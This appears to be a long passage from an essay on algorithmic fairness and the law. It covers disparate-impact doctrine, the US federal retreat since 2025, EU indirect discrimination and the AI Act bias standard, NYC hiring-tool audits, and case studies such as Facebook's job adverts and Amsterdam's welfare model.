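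Congress later wrote disparate impact into Title VII. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion in favor of narrowing the rule, sets out the three steps of a claim. The plaintiff must first show that a particular practice causes an unequal effect. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". If the employer does so, the plaintiff can still win by identifying a practice that works as well but has a less unequal effect, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

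So the law starts with something like demographic parity but accepts good reasons for departing from it. The employer's defence is largely about validity. The last step resembles Coston and colleagues' search for programs about as accurate as COMPAS but with smaller racial gaps.

Algorithms don't always fit these categories. Edwin Eboigbe argues that a discriminatory rule in the code raises a question of disparate treatment, while a pattern learned from skewed records raises one of disparate impact (paper summarised in Legal Theory Blog, *Eboigbe on Code, Data, and Design in Algorithmic Discrimination*, 2026). A third source of discrimination is a design choice that nobody tested for it, such as predicting patients' costs instead of their health. Eboigbe thinks the law on a company's duty to investigate such choices is still underdeveloped.

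### The four-fifths rule

In 1978 four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which include the four-fifths rule. If one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate, the agencies generally treat this as evidence of disparate impact.

If the program in the two-group example screens job applicants and the employer rejects everyone it flags, Group A's impact ratio is 0.71, so the employer has to justify its method. Lippert-Rasmussen's hiring committee has a much lower ratio, 0.34, because it approved 13.2% of the women and 38.8% of the men. But it judged 90% of applicants correctly, so it would have a strong defence. A committee that most people would call fair can therefore fail the impact-ratio test and still be found to have acted lawfully.

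The Guidelines don't treat 0.8 as a strict boundary, and courts have called it a rule of thumb. If a firm hires five of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8 and satisfy the rule. A firm that hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women also satisfies the rule, with a ratio of 0.84, though with so many applicants the gap is almost certainly not due to chance. The Guidelines therefore let investigators discount a large gap based on few people and take a smaller one seriously if it is statistically and practically significant.

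### The New Haven firefighters

An employer that tries to avoid disparate impact can end up committing disparate treatment. In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held written exams to choose firefighters for promotion. On the exam for lieutenants, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%), so the Black pass rate was 0.54 times the white rate. The city threw out the results because it feared that Black firefighters would sue. Firefighters who had done well on the exams then sued the city.

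In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled five to four for the firefighters who sued New Haven for discarding the results of its promotion exams. It held that the city had discarded the results because of the race of the people who passed, which was disparate treatment. The city could have justified this only with strong evidence that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. A low ratio of minority to white pass rates wasn't enough, because the exams were job-related and nobody had shown that the city had refused an equally good alternative.

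The Court did say that an employer may consider how a test will affect different groups while designing it. By that reasoning, a company that compares several equally accurate programs before using any of them, and picks the one with the smallest gap between groups, is probably safer than one that changes the results after seeing who did well. A designer who equalised error rates by wrongly flagging another 120 people in group B would have a weak legal defence, because those people would be flagged for their group membership.

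*Ricci* left open whether disparate-impact law is constitutional. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the Court would sooner or later have to face a "war between disparate impact and equal protection." According to the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the question is now ready for a very different Supreme Court.

### The federal retreat since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (Federal Register, 2025), that made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". He told agencies to give low priority to enforcing such liability and told the Attorney General to look for grounds to challenge state laws that impose it. His stated reason was that it pushes businesses to balance their workforces by race.

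In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for programmes that receive federal money. In June 2026 its Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the 1978 Guidelines were unconstitutional. The office argued that almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another, so employers who fear a lawsuit will choose people by race to avoid unequal results. In its view, an unequal effect matters only as a means of detecting probable intentional discrimination.

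This is close to Fleisher's view that a gap is evidence of unfairness and not a definition of it, but Fleisher would treat the gap as evidence of many kinds of unfairness, while the opinion treats it as evidence only of intent to discriminate. Under the opinion, a hiring program with the same fault as the hospitals' algorithm, which nobody designed to disadvantage Black patients, would usually be allowed. The opinion supports its reading with a fable mentioned in *Griggs*, in which a host offers milk to a stork and a fox in a vessel that only one can drink from. According to the opinion, the host knew this and wanted one guest to go without. But the lower courts in *Griggs* had found no intent to discriminate, so the fable is weak support for requiring signs of intent.

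The opinion would also make it much easier to justify a test. Under the Guidelines, an employer whose test has an unequal effect may have to produce a study showing that it predicts performance, and one type of study has 34 "essential" documentation requirements. The opinion instead presumes that aptitude tests and background checks are job-related, and would rule out only arbitrary practices with no plausible connection to the job. The complaint about paperwork is reasonable, but Narayanan worried that many hiring tools may not work at all. A company that measures how long applicants wait before popping a virtual balloon might now need only a plausible explanation of why patience matters to the job.

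Other agencies have followed. ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department will treat unequal effects in schools as discrimination only if they are intentional. The Federal Trade Commission gave up disparate-impact cases in August, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, planned to finish rescinding its interpretation of the 1978 Guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency had sent the plan to the White House for review by October.

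On 8 December 2026 the EEOC also voted 2–1 to stop requiring large companies to report their workers' race, ethnicity and sex each year. According to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), the commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, said that companies had misused the figures to favour some groups and that the agency could still demand data during an investigation. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against, replied that "erasing data won't erase discrimination" but would make it harder to prove. Without the annual reports, investigators will find it harder to know where to look, even if Lucas is right that some companies misused the data.

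None of this changes Title VII. The law firm Ogletree Deakins stresses that workers and state agencies can still bring disparate-impact claims, and that courts may keep using the Guidelines' principles even after the EEOC withdraws them. Former EEOC leaders called the Justice Department's opinion a risk to employers, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer who relies on the opinion could lose a private lawsuit.

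Some states have moved the other way, so an employer's duties now depend heavily on where it hires. California's rules on discrimination by automated hiring systems took effect in October 2025, and since January 2026 Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect. New York City already required bias audits of some hiring tools. Barnes & Thornburg's *EEOC Votes to Scrap 60-Year-Old Workforce Demographic Reporting Requirements* lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota and New Jersey among the states with their own demographic reporting.

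Title VII covers only employment, so the bail decisions in the COMPAS dispute are mostly outside it. The Constitution's guarantee of equal protection applies to courts, but the Supreme Court has held since 1976 that an unequal effect alone doesn't violate it. A Black defendant who could prove only that COMPAS had a higher false positive rate for Black people would be unlikely to win an equal protection claim.

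### Indirect discrimination in Europe

EU law forbids direct discrimination, which resembles disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination, which resembles disparate impact. A neutral rule discriminates indirectly if it puts people with a protected trait at a particular disadvantage, unless it pursues a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. The law sets no numerical threshold for that disadvantage.

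In 1999, the EU's Court of Justice considered a British rule that employees could claim unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. About 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met this condition, so the rate for women was 89% of the rate for men. The Court thought that this gap did not on its face show indirect discrimination, but that even a smaller gap might if it lasted long enough. Before a program could apply that ruling, someone would have to decide how small a gap could count and how long it would have to last.

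Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell made this argument at length in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2021). To automate the test, a programmer would have to specify who is disadvantaged, whom to compare them with, how big a gap matters and what would justify it. European judges decide these questions case by case, often relying on common sense instead of statistics. Wachter and her co-authors think this flexibility is valuable because it lets judges respond to new kinds of discrimination. A programmer who fixed the answers in advance would be making decisions that belong to judges.

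They still wanted judges to have better statistics, and proposed one called conditional demographic disparity. It compares a group's share of the refusals with its share of the acceptances, among people who are alike in some relevant way, such as income. In the two-group example, A receives 71% of the refusals and 42% of the acceptances before any adjustment for such similarities. A judge would then have to decide which similarities to adjust for and whether any remaining gap was justified. This division of labour seems sensible, but a company that wants to know beforehand whether its program is legal may get no clear answer.

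### The rulings on Facebook's job adverts

Sometimes the gap is so large that nobody needs a threshold. The campaign group Global Witness placed job adverts on Facebook without targeting either sex, but Facebook's algorithm delivered them very unequally. Napolitano (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, AI Companies Still Decide What “Fair” Means*, reports that in France women made up 93% of the people who saw an advert for preschool teachers and 6% of those who saw one for mechanics. If equal numbers of men and women could have seen the mechanics advert, a woman's chance of seeing it was about one-sixteenth of a man's.

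The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled in February 2025 that Facebook's delivery of job adverts was discriminatory. France's equalities regulator reached the same conclusion in October and classed the practice as indirect discrimination. The case fits that definition well, because choosing viewers by their likely interest is neutral on its face, but women who never see an advert can't apply for the job. Neither body's rulings bind a company as a court judgment would.

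Meta, which owns Facebook, rejected the French ruling. It had argued that it was only finding the people most interested in each advert, like a sports brand that advertises in a sports magazine. The comparison has some merit, because Meta's predictions of who would click may well have been accurate. But people's interests partly reflect which jobs have been open to them, and a woman who would like to be a mechanic loses an opportunity because other women didn't click. Napolitano concludes that efficiency is itself a choice about fairness. Walzer might add that a job advert, unlike an advert for running shoes, is supposed to open a job to everyone who could do it.

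### The AI Act and a draft standard on bias

The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to check their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take suitable measures against them. Systems used for hiring, credit, education and welfare count as high-risk. The act does not specify a fairness metric or how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

These duties are not yet in force. Amendments published in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems of this kind, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers delayed the rules partly so that companies would have technical standards before they applied. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that the same amendments widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias. The EEOC, meanwhile, was preparing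 to collect less of this data.

The standard on bias, prEN 18283, is still a draft and opened for public comment in October 2026. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, a project page of the German standards body DIN, a working group on "engineering aspects" in a joint committee of the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC wrote the draft. The standard's scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer", which is strange wording because the standard is meant to protect other people.

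As Napolitano describes it, the draft accepts that a system can't do well on every metric at once. A developer must identify the groups at risk, starting from the list in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. For each risk, the developer must then choose a metric, justify the choice, and set the largest acceptable error before testing. All this goes into a "bias profile" in the system's technical documents. The draft requires developers to test the data and the system's output, but only recommends testing what happens to people in practice.

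Suppose a developer applied this to the two-group example and allowed a gap of five percentage points:

| Metric chosen | Group A | Group B | Within five points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of flags that are correct | 75% | 75% | Yes |
| False negative rate | 40% | 40% | Yes |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | No |
| Share of people flagged | 40% | 16% | No |

The same program passes or fails depending on which metric the developer chooses. Having to justify the choice in writing before testing stops a company from trying every metric and reporting the best one. But a company that already knows its program's strengths could still choose a metric that favors the program and find a respectable argument for doing so.

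### Whether authority is enough

The law imposes some agreement. A US employer can't adjust test scores by race, whatever its managers believe about fairness, and European regulators could rule against Facebook without choosing between calibration and equal error rates. On the harder questions, the law mostly specifies what people have to justify, which is closer to an agreed procedure than to an agreed definition.

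Agreement of this kind can also disappear quickly. Title VII has included the words "consistent with business necessity" since 1991. The EEOC's Guidelines called for detailed evidence that a test predicts performance, but in 2026 the Justice Department decided that the statutory words require only a rational purpose. Essentially contested concepts apparently remain contested after a legislature puts them in a statute. The Supreme Court could settle what the words mean in law, but the losing side would still think the result unfair.

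In Europe, the objection is that lawmakers have left the choice of definition to standards committees, which have left it to companies. *Standardised bias?*, an article on the standards bodies' role in the AI Act, reports that some commentators see a dilemma for the committees between answering the moral questions themselves, without the legitimacy to do so, and seeking a consensus among interests that may be impossible to reconcile. Letting each developer choose a metric avoids both problems but leaves the definition of fairness unsettled.

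The public has a limited say in the standard. Drafts are confidential until a public enquiry, according to the *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) from ETUC, Europe's trade union confederation. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that certain AI standards could skip the final vote after a successful enquiry, with any comments held over for the next version. If prEN 18283 skips the vote, objections made now may have to wait for a second edition.

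There is a good argument for leaving some of the choice to developers. If pluralists are right, no committee could pick one metric for hiring, credit and welfare, and the people who build a system often know best how its mistakes affect people. Meeting the standard also wouldn't protect a company from a claim of indirect discrimination, so a judge could still reject its choice. But someone has to bring that claim. Napolitano points out that most developers of these systems will assess themselves, and that only they and the authorities will see the bias profile. A rejected applicant has no right to know in advance which metric the developer chose or how large a gap it accepted. The Facebook rulings came about because a campaign group bought adverts and counted who saw them.

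## What an audit can show without an agreed definition

Global Witness audited Facebook by counting who saw its job adverts. According to Guillaud's review *Auditer l'IA* (2026), the 2026 book *Auditing AI* defines an audit as a rigorous and systematic assessment of the main claims, expectations or standards that apply to an AI system. An auditor doesn't need a view about fairness to test whether a program flags two groups at the same rate. To test whether the program is fair, the auditor has to choose a definition of fairness, and that choice can decide the result.

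In the two-group example, a bank might refuse everyone the system flags, or a charity might help only the people it flags.

| Test | If a flag means refusal | If a flag means help |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive parity (75% of flags correct in both groups) | Pass | Pass |
| Equal false negative rates (40% in both) | Pass | Pass |
| Equal false positive rates (20% in A, 5% in B) | Fail, A worse off | Fail, B worse off |
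| Four-fifths rule | Fail, A worse off (60% against 84% accepted, ratio 0.71) | Fail, B worse off (16% against 40% helped, ratio 0.40) |

Both columns describe the same flags. The program passes two tests and fails two. Which group has grounds for complaint depends on whether a flag leads to help or refusal.

Smaller choices also affect the result, such as whether an audit compares groups by difference or by ratio. The gap in favourable decisions is 24 percentage points in both columns, so the bank and the charity would both pass a rule that allowed 25 points. Both fail the four-fifths rule, the charity by much more. The threshold for flagging also matters. If the system flagged only 100 people in A and 40 in B, the bank would accept 90% of A and 96% of B, a ratio of 0.94, and would pass the four-fifths rule, but the charity's ratio would still be 0.40.

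### How often metrics disagree

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, tried to measure such conflicts in two face recognition models, FaceNet and ArcFace. Alsayed sorted the people in a public set of photographs into four groups by the first letter of their names, then compared the groups' accuracy, false positive rates and false negative rates. A "fairness disagreement index" rescales each metric to run from 0 to 1 and compares the metrics in pairs:

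index = average over all pairs of (½ × difference in rescaled values + ½ × difference in ranks)

An index of 0 means complete agreement. Alsayed reports 1.10 to 1.14 for FaceNet and 0.99 to 1.05 for ArcFace, depending on the threshold, and concludes that the metrics substantially disagree.

This is weak evidence. In the paper's example, one group does best on all three measures and another does worst on all three, so the measures agree about who is badly served. The index is still about 0.9 if the highest number ranks first on every measure, because high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad. Replacing accuracy with the share of mistakes lowers the index to 0.02. The paper also gives one group an accuracy of 83%, which is impossible because a group with a 10% false positive rate and a 6% false negative rate must have an accuracy between 90% and 94%.

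Alsayed's finding about thresholds is more believable. As the threshold for declaring a match rose, the gap in false positive rates shrank towards zero and the gap in false negative rates grew. An auditor who looked only at false positives would have thought the model was becoming fairer.

This study doesn't show how often audits of real systems give conflicting verdicts. To find out, researchers would need error counts by group for many systems in use, and few organisations publish these counts.

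### New York's compulsory bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of some hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor must report impact ratios by sex, by race and by combinations of the two. If a tool gives scores, the auditor counts everyone above the median score as selected. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, although the employer may still face a discrimination claim.

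Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), spent hundreds of hours looking for these audits and found 116 from the law's first 16 months, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. According to an industry report, more than 98% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track applicants, often with some automated screening. But a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law, because employers largely decide whether the law covers their tools. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) is named after this problem.

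The two studies' results are compatible because one counts audits and the other counts ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found that 53% of audits contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, while Wright and colleagues found that 96% of ratios were above 0.8. Wright's 13 reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so even if only 4% are low, there is an average of just over one low ratio per report. A journalist could truthfully write that nearly every result passed or that about half the audits had a failure.

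Missing data make the ratios less certain. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, which gives women a ratio of 0.8. Another 50 applicants don't state their sex. If all 50 are women and the tool rejects them, the women's ratio falls to 0.53. If it selects them all, the ratio rises to 1.2. Gerchick and colleagues calculated such limits for the audits that gave enough information. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure was 28% if the applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

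The law allows "test data" when there are too few real records, and in at least one audit the auditor used randomly generated scores, which could not have revealed anything about the tool. Auditors may also pool the records of several employers, and JetBlue, Pfizer and two other companies seem to have published results from the same analyses. More than half of the audits included an impact ratio above 1, which should be impossible because the law defines the ratio as each group's rate divided by the highest group's rate.

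The median rule can also understate a disparity, because few employers interview half of their applicants. Suppose 550 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If both sets of scores follow bell curves with the same spread, the top tenth will contain about 122 men and 78 women. If an employer interviewed only the top tenth, the ratio would be 0.64, but the audit would still report 0.82.

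The city has done little to enforce the law. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, who audits public bodies, called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, while the city had found one. In a statement reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the comptroller's office said the city had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. The city has promised improvements, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

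### Passing overall and failing for particular jobs

Pooled records can also hide discrimination when everyone obeys the rules. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained about 4.2 million job applications that a single company, pymetrics, screened for 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thinking. For each employer, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish at least 50 current employees from random people in its database. The model recommends applicants who play like the employees, and employers seldom consider anyone the model doesn't recommend.

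Across all applications, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants was therefore 0.90, above the four-fifths mark. Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was too large to put down to chance, after allowing for the number of tests. By this standard, 10.6% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants and 5.3% on Asian applicants. These included some of the most popular positions, which received about a quarter of all applications from Black people.

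The results varied by type of job:

| Type of job | Impact ratio for Black applicants | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 0.94 | 64 | 3.1% |
| Office and administrative support | 0.83 | 41 | 7.3% |
| Business and finance | 0.83 | 115 | 13.9% |
| Management | 0.87 | 34 | 14.7% |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.81 | 48 | 16.7% |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.65 | 8 | 25.0% |

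The combined ratio would have alerted an auditor only in architecture and engineering, which had just eight positions. In the affected positions, about 41,000 more applications from Black and Asian applicants would have gone forward if the models had recommended these applicants at the same rate as the most favoured group.

In the study, the average mostly combined many mild gaps with a smaller number of severe ones. Only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on white applicants, so gaps in that direction did little to offset the ones that hurt Black applicants. Sarah Bana, one of the study's authors, explains the result in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) with a hypothetical model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. That can happen, but it doesn't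 quite match the study's data.

US law looks at each position separately, so this is a serious criticism of New York's guidance, which seems to tell auditors to merge all the data. It doesn't prove that any employer broke the law. Bommasani and colleagues had no information about how well the applicants would have done the jobs, and they couldn't tell whether a less unequal model would have worked as well. About 60% of applicants hadn't stated their race. But pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it, and outside researchers it funded had confirmed that seven of its models met this aim in training. Evidently, a model that passes before it is used can still fail with real applicants.

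The study also found a harm that impact ratios don't measure and that an auditor examining one employer at a time would miss. Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If each position had independently rejected the average 41.8% of applicants, only about 3% of people would have been rejected by all four. The models all use much the same game results, so a person rejected by one model is more likely to be rejected by another. Creel, who co-wrote the study, had warned about this kind of exclusion with Hellman.

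### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

The city of Amsterdam spent several years building Smart Check, a program to decide which welfare applications needed investigation. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and used 15 other facts, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits. They chose to define fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of all applicants in each group.

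This "false positive share" differs slightly from the false positive rate, which is calculated only among people who don't deserve investigation. In the two-group example, the share is 10% in A and 4% in B, while the rates are 20% and 5%. The city chose the share because a needless investigation can do harm, and investigators can demand bank statements or visit people's homes. It rejected predictive parity as too focused on the model's efficiency.

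The city gave journalists its error counts, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the first version of the model under four definitions:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Who does worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% | Non-Dutch |
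| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who didn't need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% | Non-Dutch |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% | Dutch |

The COMPAS dispute involved the same conflict, but over defendants rather than welfare applicants. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in the test and 60% of the others needed investigating. This difference in base rates is why the last row shows a disparity in the opposite direction.

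The developers tried to correct the bias by giving less weight in training to past cases of people with non-Western nationalities who had made errors, and more weight to similar cases of Western nationals. This nearly closed the gap on the city's chosen measure but widened the gap in the share of flags that were wrong. It also increased the disadvantage of full-time parents, who were already more likely to be wrongly flagged. A more accurate model could have narrowed several gaps at once, so Lighthouse Reports is wrong to call such trade-offs mathematically guaranteed.

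The city then tried the model on nearly 1,600 real applications in 2023, and the pattern reversed:

| Process | Nationality more often wrongly flagged | Sex more often wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Human caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model | Non-Dutch, by 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Corrected model, before the pilot | Roughly equal | Men, as before |
| Corrected model, in the pilot | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

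According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), Amsterdam's welfare model flagged more people than caseworkers did and was no better at finding the right ones. The city stopped the pilot in November 2023, after spending about €500,000. The city's own research site, openresearch.amsterdam, reports instead that the model seemed to perform better than the old method and that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

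"Inconclusive" may be the right description of the bias, since Lighthouse Reports doesn't test whether the reversal could be due to chance. Suppose, for illustration, that the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. That is about 22% more women than men, but a difference at least this large would arise by chance about 15% of the time even if the model treated the sexes alike. The training data may also have caused the reversal, because more than half of its cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants in practice.

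The Participation Council, which includes welfare recipients and their advocates, objected to more than the error rates. In 2022 it told the city to stop the project, arguing that testing everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. A perfect result on the city's measure would not have answered this objection. But the city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. An audit would have missed this bias if it had compared the model only with an ideal of equal errors, and not with the process it was replacing.

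### How to choose a test one can pass

Amsterdam chose its measure before testing and abandoned the model when the model failed. A company with a product to sell has a reason to test first and then choose a measure that its product passes. Researchers call this "discrimination-hacking", after p-hacking, in which scientists try different analyses until one gives the result they want. In the two-group example, a vendor could truthfully advertise that its flags are equally reliable in both groups and that it misses the same share of cases in each. A reader would not learn from this that the system wrongly flags people in A four times as often as people in the other group.

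If a company tries several fairness tests, even an unfair program is likely to pass at least one. A program with a 30% chance of passing each of five unrelated tests would have an 83% chance of passing at least one. Real fairness metrics are related, so the true figure would be lower, but the company can also vary the threshold, the groups, the period and the data, which gives it more chances to pass.

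New York's law fixes the metric, which closes one of these routes but leaves most of the others open. If one client's results are unequal, a vendor can pool them with those of clients whose results are better. Gerchick and colleagues also describe an auditor that announced that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor had failed anyone.

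The draft European standard requires developers to choose their metric before testing. This rule would work better if they had to register the metric with a regulator, because otherwise nobody outside the company can be sure that they chose it before testing.

### What an honest audit report would state

An auditor can't certify that a system is fair to the satisfaction of people who define fairness differently. But the auditor can give all of them the facts they need to judge it. For the bank in the two-group example, a summary might look like this:

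| What to report | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Definition and reason | Equal false positive rates, because the main harm is refusing people who would have repaid |
| Result | Not met: 20% in A, 5% in B |
| Results on rival definitions | 75% of flags correct in both groups; 40% of defaulters missed in both; acceptance ratio 0.71 |
| Uncertainty | Margins of about 3.5 points for A and 1.5 for B, if the bank lent to everyone during the test |
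| Validity | 75% of flagged people defaulted, against 19% of the others |
| Who chose the objective | The bank's credit department, without consulting applicants |

The entry on uncertainty depends on an expensive experiment in which the bank accepted people it had flagged. If the bank had refused them, as banks normally do, the auditor would have to report the result as unknown.

Sample size matters even when the data are complete. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that auditors who compare a single number with a fixed threshold raise false alarms about small groups and miss real gaps in large ones. Ferrara's method calculates the smallest gap an audit could detect in a group of a given size. This would be useful in New York, where auditors may leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. An auditor could instead report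 that there were, say, too few Native American applicants to detect anything but a very large gap, which is different from finding no gap.

Validity belongs in an audit report because a useless tool can have equal results for every group. Amsterdam tested whether Smart Check worked, and journalists reported that the results were disappointing. Such results were a reason to drop the model, whatever one thinks about fairness.

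The last row may matter most. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to name who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered, who controls the system, who bears its errors and who can contest a decision. They warn that without this information an audit can lead to "bias laundering", in which a political choice about what to predict is presented to the public as a technical finding. An auditor who had to explain why cost was a good measure of need would probably have noticed the problem with the health algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness. The auditor could record the choice to predict costs without deciding whether it was right.

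A report also needs to describe the system people actually face by giving the job, the threshold, the employer's own data and the version of the program. Gerchick and colleagues couldn't identify the job in 62% of New York's audits. They recommend a public archive because some employers replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

### Whether to require one metric

A government could avoid much of this by making every company use the same metric. People could then compare products, and companies could no longer choose the metric that made them look best. Gerchick and colleagues could combine audits of tools from 22 vendors only because the law had made all of them report the same ratio. A rule with a pass mark is also easier to enforce than a duty to give good reasons. An inspector can check whether a ratio is above 0.8, but may struggle to judge whether a company's choice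 of metric was reasonable. The impact ratio can also be calculated without knowing how rejected applicants would have performed.

The main objection to auditing a single metric is that it is too simple. Lippert-Rasmussen's accurate hiring committee would fail, while a tool that picked people at random would usually pass. A metric that suits hiring may not suit welfare investigations. If companies know which number the government will check, they'll improve that number first, perhaps by making the program worse for the favoured group.

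New York's experience shows that requiring a metric doesn't guarantee comparable results. Some auditors calculated the ratio from real applicants, others from pooled applicants or random numbers, and they disagreed about which group to divide by. The city would probably gain more from fixing the data rules and finding the employers who publish nothing than from adding a pass mark to the present law.

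A government could also make audits comparable without choosing a definition, by requiring companies to publish four counts for each group: people correctly flagged, wrongly flagged, correctly left alone and missed. Anyone could then calculate every result in the verdict table. Amsterdam gave journalists these counts for eight ways of dividing applicants, which is how the journalists discovered the effect on parents, a group the city hadn't checked. Employers couldn't supply all four counts, because they don't know how the people they rejected would have performed. But they could report how many people in each group applied for each job and how many the tool recommended.

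This seems the best minimum requirement, because supporters of calibration and of equal error rates could both use the numbers, and a company would gain little by advertising only its best number. But a regulator that wanted to ban a program based on those counts would still have to choose a metric and decide how large a gap to allow.
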